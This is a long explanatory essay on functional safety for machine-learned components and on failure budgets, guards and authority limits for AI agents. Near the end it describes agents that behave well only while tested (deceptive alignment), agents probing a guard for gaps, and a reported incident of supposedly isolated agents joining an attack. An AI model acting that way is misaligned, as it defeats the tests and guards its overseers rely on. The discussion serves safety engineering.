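The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 lists artificial intelligence among its software techniques, but only for "fault correction", meaning software that forecasts faults or reacts to them while the plant runs. The entry is neutral at SIL 1 and "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. A designer may still use such software at those levels but must justify it to the assessor. The entry does not cover programs trained on examples to decide when to shut a plant down.

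In machine learning, developers give a program many examples with the right answers and adjust its parameters until its outputs match those answers. Suppose the vessel's owner wants a trip that detects trouble before the pressure reaches 12 bar. A classifier trained this way could use the pressure, its rate of change, the feed temperature and the vibration of the control valve to determine whether to close the feed.

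### What a learned function lacks

The ordinary trip has a one-sentence specification: close the feed within five seconds of the pressure reaching 12 bar. The classifier has no such specification, only training examples. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually called TR 5469, describes learned functions as driven more by data than by a specification. If the examples include no blocked outlet, the classifier's response to one depends on how training happened to turn out, and a tester has no written requirement to check it against.

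ISO/IEC also warns that training can favour common cases over rare but critical ones. Demands on a trip are rare by design. With one reading a second and one demand every ten years, a thousand plant-years of records contain about 30 billion normal readings and about 100 demands.

Reviewers also cannot find errors in a learned program by reading it, the way an engineer could have found the line with the faulty noise filter in the vessel's original program. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a network for recognising handwritten digits that, though small, has 203,530 adjustable parameters. A reviewer cannot tell from any one of them which digits the network will misread.

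A part-by-part failure analysis does not help much either, because a learned classifier can miss a demand even when every part works and the code runs as written. Very small changes in its input can also change its answer, so an intruder might cause a miss by altering a reading slightly.

According to ISO/IEC, when a program keeps learning in service, its behaviour gradually moves away from what people tested, which undermines the earlier tests. The vessel's owner could avoid this by freezing the parameters before the tests and treating every later change as a new version.

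These difficulties vary with the program. A program is easy to review if it learns only two constants in a known equation relating pressure to gas temperature. ISO/IEC expects developers to be able to show that a model meets existing safety standards where a known scientific relationship makes the model transparent and sufficiently complete.

### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 therefore sorts AI technology into three classes:

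- Class I: developers can build and review it under existing functional safety standards.
- Class II: the existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that give it the properties it needs.
- Class III: nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods.

The program with two learned constants would probably be class I. The vessel's classifier might be class II if its few inputs allow thorough testing. A large language model that reads the operators' log and decides when to trip would be hard to put in any class but III.

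A separate scale covers how the technology is used.

| Usage level | Role of the AI technology | Possible example on the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make the function's decisions automatically | A classifier that closes the feed |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make those decisions | A self-test that looks for strange transmitter readings |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can then decide automatically | A tool that writes the trip's program |
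| B2 | Used only in development, with no such automatic decision | A tool that suggests test cases |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A learned controller that changes how often the pressure rises |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated well enough not to affect it | A program that forecasts gas sales |

The class and the usage level together indicate the relative risk. A class III program may need no special treatment at level D, but at level A1 the vessel would depend on the same program to keep it from bursting.

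TR 5469 covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment protected by a conventional safety function, and as a tool for designing safety functions. It deals only with guards and protective devices, and offers no method for using AI to make a process inherently safe or to write warnings for users.

Developers who cannot directly show compliance follow a three-stage procedure that separately examines how they acquire the data, how the program learns from it, and how the finished program turns inputs into outputs. At each stage they choose the properties the system needs and derive acceptance criteria from them. For the vessel's classifier, a criterion for the data might be a minimum number of recorded fast pressure rises, and one for the outputs might be a limit on the share of those rises that it misses. The certification company Nemko compares the stages to the familiar chain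 of sensor, controller and actuator, which helps safety engineers understand the procedure. The acceptance criteria still depend on the application, so two developers could choose different ones.

An AI design tool raises fewer new questions if people can check its output. An engineer can read and test an AI-written trip program like any other. Omissions are harder to catch, and an AI tool that drafted the vessel's hazard study could leave out the blocked outlet, just as a human team could.

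### The third edition of IEC 61508

ISO/IEC presents the classes as an example of a classification scheme. In the 2025 draft of the third edition of IEC 61508, IEC uses them to define the standard's scope. The draft covers class I software, covers class II software only in combination with extra requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440, and excludes class III software. Part 4 of the draft, which IEC circulated in February 2025, adds definitions of the classes.

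The scope now depends on a judgement about which methods are good enough. A supplier has a commercial reason to argue that its network is class II, much as a transmitter supplier benefits from a type A classification. If an assessor disagrees, there is no measured quantity to settle the dispute.

The draft allows hardware to have a SIL whatever class of software it runs, including class III. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a SIL 3 processor for a trip function whose machine-learned program falls outside the standard. The buyer needs to know the SIL of the whole function, as with a SIL 3 logic solver in an ordinary trip.

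TS 22440 is meant to turn the guidance of TR 5469 into requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements for use alongside functional safety standards. Part 1 covers the same three uses of AI as TR 5469 and adds verification to the tasks of a design tool. The British proposal for the series, from BSI, covers all types of AI, with details on machine learning and general considerations on how security threats affect safety.

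The comment period for Part 3, a set of examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and its ISO/IEC project entry, *Artificial intelligence*, still listed it as a committee draft that spring. If IEC keeps the 2025 rule and publishes first, developers of class II software will have a standard that refers to unfinished requirements.

The final vote on IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, and a few days later IEC had not yet published the new edition. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* predicts publication in early 2027. IEC's summary of changes to the final version lists a "clarification" on AI and software technology classes, with references to external guidance, but does not mention the rule for class II. Until publication, a developer should treat that rule as a proposal.

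### Estimating how often a learned component fails

None of these classes gives the vessel's classifier a failure probability. Dong and colleagues propose a way to estimate one. Their measure is the probability that the program misclassifies the next input it meets in service, which they regard as an extension of PFD:

λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx.

Here I(x) is 1 if the program gets input x wrong and 0 otherwise. Op(x) is the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in use. Nobody can evaluate the integral directly, so they divide the possible inputs into small cells and add up

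λ ≈ Σ (probability that an input falls in the cell × error probability within the cell).

With only three large cells, an illustrative calculation for the vessel's classifier looks like this.

| Kind of demand | Share of demands | Share missed | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rise, warm feed | 80% | 0.1% | 0.0008 |
| Slow rise, cold feed | 18% | 0.5% | 0.0009 |
| Fast rise | 2% | 20% | 0.0040 |
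| Total | 100% | | 0.0057 |

The classifier alone would exceed the trip's whole target of 0.005, and fast rises cause 70% of its misses. The result also depends heavily on the demand profile. With the same classifier, the total would be 0.0117, which is SIL 1, if fast rises made up 5% of demands and warm, slow rises 77%.

The full method has four steps. Dong and colleagues first measure the smallest distance between recorded examples with different right answers and make the cells smaller than that, so that each cell should have only one right answer. They estimate each cell's probability by smoothing the recorded inputs into a continuous distribution. They then draw random inputs within each cell and count the errors. Finally, they combine the results across cells and calculate an upper confidence bound.

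Their main example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. Each input is a point in a square, and the program has to assign it to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green signals. The smallest distance between the classes was 0.004013, so they divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide. They also tried two other artificial data sets, one sparse and one dense.

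| Data set | Errors on ordinary test data | Average error over all cells | Estimate weighted by use | Upper bound, 97.5% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 |

For the Siemens data, the weighted estimate is higher than the plain average because the program makes most of its errors near the boundary between the classes, where inputs are also most common. The plain average ignores how often each input occurs, so it would have made the program look about 40% better than the weighted estimate does.

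The upper bounds are surprisingly close to the estimates. For the Siemens data, the published variance is 0.000004, which should give an upper bound of 0.0088 by the method's formula. The published bound of 0.0049 follows only if 0.000004 is a standard deviation instead. In that case, the bound is so close to the estimate because the calculation treats errors in different cells as independent.

The gap between the weighted estimates and the ordinary test error rates is more worrying. Dong and colleagues assume that their data represent real use. If the test data do too, the test error rate estimates the same probability, yet it is nearly four times the weighted estimate for the Siemens data and almost ten times for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the program's robustness to small changes in its inputs.

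The method's treatment of empty cells, which contain no recorded example, may also explain the gap. Nobody knows the right answer in these cells, so Dong and colleagues let the program classify random points in each cell and take its most common answer as correct. If the program is wrong throughout an empty cell, the method records no errors there. This would make the estimate too low, especially where data are sparse, which fits with the gap shrinking to a factor of 1.5 for the dense data. Three data sets are too few to prove this explanation, but an assessor would have good reason to use the higher test error until somebody resolves the difference.

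### Seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues state seven assumptions openly, which makes it possible to check them against the vessel.

| Assumption | Difficulty for the vessel's classifier |
|---|---|
| A measurable distance separates inputs with different right answers | Safe and dangerous conditions can be almost identical near the limit |
| The data represent actual use | The records contain very few demands |
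| All inputs in a cell have the same right answer | A cell at the limit contains both safe and dangerous conditions |
| The program does better than random guessing in every cell | It may be wrong throughout a condition missing from its training, such as a blocked outlet |
| Inputs are evenly spread within a cell | Readings may cluster at one edge, though this matters little in small cells |
| The estimates for all cells are independent | An error in the share of cold-weather demands affects many cells at once |
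| When only a sample of cells is tested, the sampling causes nearly all the uncertainty | The estimated profile may be far more uncertain than the sampling |

The separation between classes is plausible for photographs, since there is no gradual transition between a pipe and an oil barrel, but much less plausible for a pressure limit, where 11.99 and 12.01 bar need different answers. The method cautiously counts a cell known to contain both answers as wrong every time, but it detects such a cell only if the records include examples of both.

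The number of cells also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. With 250 divisions for each of its four inputs, the vessel's classifier would need 3.9 billion cells. Testing them all would take about five years at 0.04 seconds per cell, the rate in the Siemens example. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 inputs, so for images Dong and colleagues compress the data to a few features, estimate the profile from those, and test a random sample of cells.

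They applied this version to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment. Its program had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, a gas tank and the docking cage. They used a hazard study and a fault tree to trace how a misclassified object could lead to a wrong path and bring the vehicle too close to the equipment. To make the program more robust, they trained a version of it on images with small, deliberate disturbances. This lowered its estimated error probability, but its average precision, a score for how well it finds objects, fell from 0.92 to 0.85 on ordinary test images.

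The same training worked less well on a real wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs. Average precision fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues concluded that the loss of accuracy could outweigh the gain in robustness. An owner who specified only robustness might therefore get a less accurate classifier.

The underwater vehicle had no established safety target. One suggestion is to compare it with human divers and remote operators, but records of human performance may be lacking. LOPA teams had the same difficulty when estimating how often operators miss alarms.

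An error probability per input also differs from a failure probability per demand. Suppose the vessel's classifier takes one reading a second and wrongly reports danger in 0.49% of them. It would then close the feed about every three and a half minutes. Requiring three such readings in a row would reduce this to about once in 100 days if the errors were independent. The errors probably would not be independent, because whatever misleads the classifier in one second is usually still there in the next.

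### Guards around a learned component

TR 5469 also describes ways to limit the damage when a learned component is wrong. A monitor can switch to a conventional backup when something looks abnormal, a supervisor can keep the outputs within fixed limits, or several learned programs can vote.

Voting helps least when the programs were trained on the same data. Suppose two classifiers each miss 2% of demands and either can close the feed. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same demand 0.04% of the time. If half of each classifier's misses came from gaps in the shared training data, that figure would be about 1%. Butler and Finelli's doubts about separately written programs apply at least as strongly here.

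Fraunhofer IKS's *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026) describes a safety design that combines several of these protections. The German research institute developed it for Hitachi between August 2024 and March 2025. A simulated robot arm moved a workpiece while a person entered its working area in different ways. The arm's path planner had learned by trial and error, a method that gives no guarantee about its output. The engineers therefore surrounded the planner with an "AI Safety Envelope", a set of self-protecting, self-monitoring and self-checking measures.

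In tests across 10,000 simulated scenarios, every measure made the robot safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the planner could have finished safely, which is equivalent to a spurious trip. Fraunhofer IKS considers the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

These tests are good evidence that the measures complement one another, but 10,000 scenarios could not establish a high SIL. Even if none had been unsafe, the 3/p rule would support an upper limit of only 0.0003 on the probability of an unsafe event per scenario. If a worker enters the robot's area six times an hour, that limit allows one unsafe event in about 560 hours. SIL 2 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, so the engineers would need about 18 million representative scenarios without an unsafe one. A conventional guard,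 such as a light curtain that stops the arm, is more practical because engineers can calculate the guard's failure rates.

On the vessel, this means leaving the ordinary trip in place and letting a learned controller adjust the feed. The trip does not depend on how the controller reaches its decisions, but the controller affects how often the trip has to act. Suppose the controller increases production by running the vessel closer to its limits, and dangerous pressure rises increase from 0.1 to 2 a year. If the operator still misses one alarm in ten, demands on the trip increase from 0.01 to 0.2 a year. The trip's required PFD falls from 0.005 to 0.00025, which is SIL 3, and even the best of the vessel's designs, at 0.0005, no longer meets it.

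The owner would have to measure the new demand rate, limit how close to the trip point the controller may run, or build a better trip. The owner could not avoid this by claiming that the controller is exceptionally reliable, because the usual limit on such claims for ordinary control systems still applies.

A guard also protects only against the hazards it can detect, and only if the equipment has a safe state it can reach in time. The pressure trip would not detect a learned controller feeding the wrong mixture at 8 bar. Stopping works well for the vessel and usually for a robot arm, but a vehicle that brakes suddenly in traffic may cause another accident.

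### European law and security guidance

The EU's AI Act originally classed AI safety components of machinery as high-risk and set requirements for their data governance, cybersecurity and quality management. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed on an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, so that these requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

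The European Trade Union Confederation objects in Social Europe that this leaves a gap. It gives the example of a forklift whose AI system should brake for a person but fails to recognise one. During the transition, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, but the confederation points out that a standard cannot create a legal duty. It also fears that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude such a braking system.

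Supporters of the change wanted to spare manufacturers from two overlapping sets of rules. The confederation replies that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication. Its concern about the delay is reasonable, though machinery will still be regulated in the meantime. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A manufacturer could argue that a program with frozen parameters no longer evolves, so the wording may not cover some of the systems the confederation has in mind.

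The change matters more for robots and forklifts than for the vessel, because pressure equipment has its own EU law. Neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation sets a failure probability, so engineers will still have to take their numeric targets from standards such as IEC 61508, whose rules for learned software are unfinished.

In December 2025, the American security agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise owners to understand AI's particular risks, check that there is a good reason to use it, test and govern it, and keep human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms. The advice is voluntary and sets no numeric targets. For the vessel, it supports keeping the learned controller and the trip on separate systems, so that an intruder who alters the controller's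 parameters over a network cannot reach the trip by the same route.

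## Failure budgets as a limit on the authority of AI systems

The learned controller on the vessel can only adjust the feed, and the pressure trip protects the vessel if the controller makes a mistake. An AI agent, a language model that works through a task by calling software tools, may issue refunds, change databases, send messages or rewrite programs. Its authority is the set of actions it may take without prior human approval, and a company that deploys an agent must decide how large to make that set.

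A failure budget could limit an AI agent's authority in three ways. A company could set a numeric target for the agent itself, much as the IEC does for an automatic trip. It could set the target for an independent conventional guard and let the agent act only where the guard can stop it. Or it could give the agent a failure budget and reduce its authority as observed failures use up that budget.

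### One serious error in a century

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the company tolerates one serious error per century. A century contains about 36.5 million actions, so each may be a serious error with a probability of at most

1 / 36,500,000 = 0.000000027.

The company needs about 110 million representative actions without a serious error to claim this with 95% confidence, by the 3/p rule for failure-free tests. At 1,000 actions a day, that would take about 300 years.

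A thousand copies of the agent could finish the test in 110 days. But if the company deploys all of them, the same error probability allows ten serious errors a year. If the limit of one per century applies to all the copies together, the error probability per action has to be a thousand times lower, and testing with a thousand copies takes 300 years again.

If a guard misses one serious error in 100, and its failures are independent of the agent's, the agent can attempt one serious error a year and stay within the failure budget. The table shows how much evidence the company needs with guards of different quality, at 95% confidence for each part.

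| PFD of the guard | Serious errors the agent may attempt | Error-free actions needed | Time at 1,000 a day | Simulated errors the guard must stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 1 in 100 years | 110 million | 300 years | – |
| 0.1 | 1 in 10 years | 11 million | 30 years | 30 |
| 0.01 | 1 a year | 1.1 million | 3 years | 300 |
| 0.001 | 10 a year | 110,000 | 110 days | 3,000 |

Either claim could be wrong, so the company needs 97.5% confidence in each to have 95% in both. For the guard with a PFD of 0.01, this raises the requirement to about 1.35 million actions and 370 simulated errors. In the last row, a demand on the guard occurs almost every month, so the company has to test the guard more often than that.

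### What agents achieve

Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, made a similar calculation for image classifiers. At ten images a second, a classifier would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to fail less than once in 1,000 hours, the least strict numeric target for aircraft software. That error probability is almost the same as the agent's. The best classifiers at the time misclassified more than 1 in 100 images, though they have improved since. Lohn admits that the target may be unfair because these classifiers already outperformed people, but replies that critical systems have had a century to adapt to fallible human operators.

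Most published scores for agents count completed tasks. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures task length by how long a skilled human would take, and reports the lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a 50% length of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with METR's current tasks. Even at the 80% length, the model fails one task in five. Neither length can be converted into a PFD, because many of the failures may be unfinished work that harms nobody.

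Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured whether agents behave the same way each time. They gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, two sets of tasks. One set had 165 tasks for a general assistant, and the other had 26 customer-service tasks for a simulated airline. Each model attempted every task five times. If it succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

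(2p − 1)².

Five successes in five attempts score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score measures how well people can predict the result, regardless of whether the result is good.

Consistency was low for all the models, and overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Many models did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, although most handled simulated tool faults well. Newer models gave more accurate estimates of their own chances of success and broke far fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

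These tests can compare models, but they are far too small to support a failure budget. Five attempts at 26 airline tasks make 130 runs. Even if a model made no serious errors and the runs were independent, the 3/p rule would support a limit no lower than 2.3% per task.

Rabanser and colleagues regard their measures as a first step towards formal limits like those in IEC 61508. They don't claim to measure a classical failure rate, which would require a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. All three are hard to establish for an agent, because it can reach the right result by an unsafe route, it may encounter web pages and instructions that nobody listed in advance, and the software around it keeps changing.

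### Failures that nobody has seen yet

A developer who finds an agent deleting the wrong files can block that action, but undiscovered failures are harder to deal with. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that the next output will contain a new kind of failure.

The method builds on a 1953 estimator that ecologists can use to judge how many species they have missed. If most species in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more to find. Suppose the company tests its agent on 100,000 actions and finds 40 kinds of failure, five of them exactly once. The estimated probability that the next action will fail in a new way is 5/100,000 = 0.00005, or one new kind of failure every 20,000 actions, which is every 20 days.

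But developers rarely fix the length of a test in advance, and instead stop when the results seem good enough. If they check an ordinary 95% limit every day and stop the first time it looks acceptable, the chance of a wrong conclusion is higher than 5%. Li and colleagues construct an upper limit that stays valid however often developers check it. On records of real coding agents, this limit was tighter than the one given by a simple correction for repeated checks.

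This gives developers a sound rule for when to stop testing, but it does not make testing much shorter. Even if no new failure appears in n actions, that result cannot justify a limit much below 3/n. The method also counts a failure as dealt with once somebody has seen it, so if the fix does not work, the same failure can recur without affecting the estimate.

### Proving that a system is safe

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, make the strongest case for a numeric target on the AI system itself. They argue that AI systems may soon be as critical to safety as aircraft and nuclear plants, and should meet standards at least as strict. They also argue that tests alone will not be enough, because testers can miss serious failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release. For comparison,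 they note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within the model. For the vessel, the model would be the equations for gas flow and pressure, and the specification would be that the pressure never exceeds 16 bar. The verifier would have to prove that no command from the learned controller could break this rule, or calculate an upper limit on the probability that one would.

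"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to check. Improvised tests are level 1, and tools that automatically search for inputs that cause failures are levels 4 and 5. At level 8, the developer knows how much of the possible behaviour the search has covered after a limited time. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. The paper classes only levels 8 to 10 as strong.

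A proof could replace 300 years of tests, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model it uses. If the model omits the vessel's blocked outlet, the vessel can still burst even when the proof for the controller is perfect. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the model to cover all relevant effects and to err on the side of caution. This is realistic for one vessel. They acknowledge that a robust specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed model of the world. They expect AI to help write specifications and proofs, and suggest starting with narrow tasks such as translating code between programming languages. Nobody has yet shown that such a model is feasible for an agent with broad authority.

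### Authority only where a guard works

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a conceptual formula that multiplies the probability of failure by the value at risk, the agent's authority, and the number of steps the failure spreads through before someone catches it. Authority has no unit, but the formula shows that a company can reduce expected harm by limiting what an unreliable agent may do, without making it more reliable.

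A guard can make such a limit precise. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a self-driving car with monitors that check whether conditions still match the assumptions behind its design. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of safety rules. A guard for an office agent could be an ordinary program that blocks the agent from deleting files outside one folder or paying more than €500. Engineers can test that program much more thoroughly than they can test the agent.

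The benefit depends on how many kinds of error the guard can recognise. Suppose it misses 1% of the errors it was built to stop, but 5% of the agent's serious errors are of other kinds, such as a misleading letter to a customer. The share that gets through is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.0595.

The company now needs 18 years of tests (6.5 million error-free actions) instead of three. Even a guard that caught every error it was built for would only reduce this to 15 years. If the company instead requires a person to write the letters, and the agent has no other way to make errors the guard can't recognise, the test takes three years again. The agent should therefore be allowed to take only those actions where the guard can recognise the errors it might make.

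To apply this rule, the company has to sort actions reliably. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses seven classes. A program assigns each action to a class from the tool's technical specification, so an agent cannot change the class by describing its action differently. Each class has a fixed default for when the agent may not proceed.

| Class | Example | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Look up an order | Carry it out |
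| Add information | Add an entry to a log | Carry it out |
| Small payment | Refund below a fixed limit | Carry it out |
| Reversible change | Overwrite an address | Record the change without making it |
| Destructive change | Delete a database table | Log the proposal |
| Large payment | Refund above the limit | Draft it for human approval |
| External commitment | Send a contract to a supplier | Pass it to a human operator |

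These defaults suit office work because the program can hold an action before it takes effect. They are harder to apply when the danger depends on what the action means. For example, a program can check the size of a refund much more easily than it can decide whether a customer deserves one.

Other researchers also link authority to protection. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, accepts more autonomy only with stronger checks, triggers for undoing changes, budgets and audit records. It calls this a qualitative rule, not a measurement. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes certificates that state the maximum autonomy an agent may have. A certificate would be more useful if it also named the guard and its PFD, since the same agent could be acceptable with one guard and dangerous with another.

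### Budgets that failures use up

The argument for a shrinking budget is that the agent can start work without anyone first proving that its failure probability is tiny. The company gives the agent limited authority at first, counts its failures, and withdraws authority if there are too many. Teams that run online services already use error budgets in a similar way, postponing risky changes when a service fails more often than its target allows.

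*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) applies this idea to agents that write software and calls autonomy a "budgeted privilege". An agent's plan uses up money, an allowance for risk, and the attention of the people who review its work. The company chooses the plan with the highest value of

expected benefit − λ × cost − μ × expected loss from failures − ν × human attention,

where λ, μ and ν are weights that it sets itself. Mandatory security and reliability limits still apply. Without them, a profitable plan could outweigh any expected loss, whereas a trip's maximum PFD doesn't rise when the plant makes more money.

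Serious errors are too rare for the company to judge an agent by counting them. An agent that makes them at ten times the limit of one per century would still run for ten years on average before its first. The company needs more frequent warnings, which a guard can provide by logging every error it blocks.

With a guard PFD of 0.01, the agent may attempt an average of one serious error a year. Suppose the company halves the agent's authority after four blocked attempts in a year. An agent that averages one attempt a year would reach four in only 2% of years, compared with 73% for an agent that averages five and 99% for one that averages ten. The rule therefore detects an agent far over the limit within a year or two, usually before any serious error gets past the guard.

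A failure budget can limit an AI system's authority only if somebody notices the failures. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examines whether agents acknowledge their first mistake in a task, either unprompted or only after an error message. Two AI judges also looked for unsafe actions in every run, including successful ones. They disagreed so much that the paper reports the frequency of unsafe actions as a range. A budget based on such judgements could run out under one judge and be almost unused under the other. Counting the blocked actions in a guard's log is more reliable, though the log will miss whatever the guard cannot recognise.

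Chen's method deducts from a fixed budget before the agent acts, so it doesn't need to observe failures. For each risky action, a program makes a cautious estimate of the reserve needed relative to the safe default, and subtracts it from the budget. If the remaining budget can't cover an action, the agent takes the default instead. Each risky action therefore reduces the agent's remaining authority, even if nothing goes wrong, much as each risk an insurer covers leaves less capital to cover others.

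In four settings, including a database, refunds and records of simulated airline service, small budgets blocked most risky actions and larger ones released more. The budget needed to release half of them ranged 22-fold, from 289 to 6,457 units. Chen also let three models work on a real database. The program prevented all losses at a low budget, but the models differed in how often they proposed further actions after a refusal.

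Such a budget limits exposure but doesn't measure whether the agent is reliable, so a good agent and a bad one that propose the same actions use the same amount of it. Small payments also use none of the budget. An agent that makes 1,000 refunds of €499 a day under a €500 limit could give away almost half a million euros a day. Chen's companion paper addresses how large actions can be split into small ones, but a company would still be wise to limit the daily total.

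### The example of driverless cars

Driverless cars are well suited to gathering safety evidence through gradual deployment, because operators can count exposure in miles, people broadly agree that a collision is a failure, and human drivers provide a standard of comparison. Dong and colleagues suggest using a principle from existing safety regulation called "globally at least equivalent", which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as what it replaces.

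Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a car drives a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would pass the test 37% of the time. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on the failure rate is three per million miles.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reported that Waymo, the American driverless car company, had driven more than 20 million miles and simulated more than 10 billion. Those figures are now well out of date. The number of miles needed to show that a driverless car is no worse than human drivers depends on the kind of accident. If, to use round figures for illustration, human drivers have one injury crash per million miles and one fatal crash per 100 million, the car would need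 about three million miles without an injury crash and about 300 million without a fatal one. A company can therefore have good evidence on injuries long before it has comparable evidence on deaths.

Regulators have approved small numbers of cars in limited areas so that failures there can inform the next decision. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes work by Peter Bishop and colleagues on this "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation at one stage supports a somewhat larger deployment at the next. They consider the practice inevitable and use conservative Bayesian inference to limit the risk at each stage.

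An agent could earn authority in the same way, but its actions differ from one another more than miles do. A million correct address changes are little evidence that it will handle a large payment correctly. The company would need separate evidence for each class of action, and the agent may have the least experience with the most dangerous classes.

### Evidence that no longer applies

All these methods assume that the tests resemble real use. Lohn points out that developers usually test a model on data from the same source as its training data, while real inputs may differ. He found that performance fell gradually as inputs became less like the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's. Li and colleagues can adjust their limit for differences between test tasks and real ones, but only if developers know what those differences are. The adjustment does not cover surprises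 in the real tasks, such as a new kind of fraud. A monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions could return the agent to human control until the company has tested the agent in those conditions.

Evidence about one version of a model may not apply to the next. Rabanser and colleagues warn that even a small change to an agent's instructions can alter its behaviour. If the supplier updates the model every three months, each version takes only about 91,000 actions. Even if none of them is a serious error, that record supports a claim of one serious error in 30 days at best. To reach one per century, the company needs a guard with a PFD of about 0.0008, in the SIL 3 range. The guard can stay the same when the model changes, so the evidence for it remains valid. The company could also freeze the model, but it would then miss improvements, including security fixes.

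A capable agent might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues call this deceptive alignment and argue that it is hard to rule out by testing. If an agent does this, 110 million clean test actions don't show that it will behave well in real use. As with the intruder at the Saudi plant, the agent would choose when the failure happened, so the failure would not be random. This is one reason Dalrymple and colleagues prefer proofs based on a model of the system and its surroundings.

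A guard also helps here because it works during real use. But its PFD of 0.01 was measured on accidental errors, and an agent that looked for gaps in the guard could send every harmful action through one. The guard therefore has to run where the agent can't change it, and the company has to remove actions the guard can't check.

### Copies and safe states

A second copy of the same model is a poor guard because both copies can make the same mistake, as can two classifiers trained on the same data. Rabanser and colleagues add that an agent can accept the previous agent's false statement as fact. METR's August 2026 report found that hundreds of supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had joined the July attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of different models could detect malicious inputs, but the company would have to measure how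 independently the models fail.

Many tasks also have no state as safe as a closed feed valve. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, explains that stopping an industrial robot mid-movement can create a new danger. A robot holding a heavy part over a worker should not let go when it loses its authorisation. He recommends that engineers approve a safe way to end each action in advance, withdraw authorisation at random moments during tests, and compare what the robot does with the approved plan. They should also record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the motors.

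For office tasks, the safe state is often to wait for a person. This takes up people's attention, and they miss things too. If HSE's estimate for a typical operator applied to a person reviewing an agent's payments, the reviewer would miss one bad payment in ten. A reviewer who sees hundreds of good payments a day may well do worse. Human approval is therefore a guard with its own PFD, and the company should test it with deliberate errors, as it would test a program.

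### Harm without an agreed scale

The vessel's budget is measured in deaths, but an AI agent can lose money, reveal private data, break software or mislead a customer, and these harms have no common unit. Rabanser and colleagues give violations of low, medium and high severity the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 1. One high-severity violation therefore counts as much as four low-severity ones, which is hard to defend if the high-severity one deletes a company's records. They recognise that averages can be misleading and report safety separately from their overall reliability score.

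*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates failures by the scope of the harm, whether people can reverse it, how autonomous the agent was, and how easily someone could detect the failure in time. The ratings are the authors' judgements, which they say nobody has validated.

Frequency can mislead even when the harm from every error can be measured in money. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors a year that cost €100 each, and one error a century that costs €10 million. The frequent errors cost €10,000 a year, and the rare one costs €100,000 a year on average. A company that looked only at the number of errors would put nearly all its effort into the frequent ones, which cost a tenth as much.

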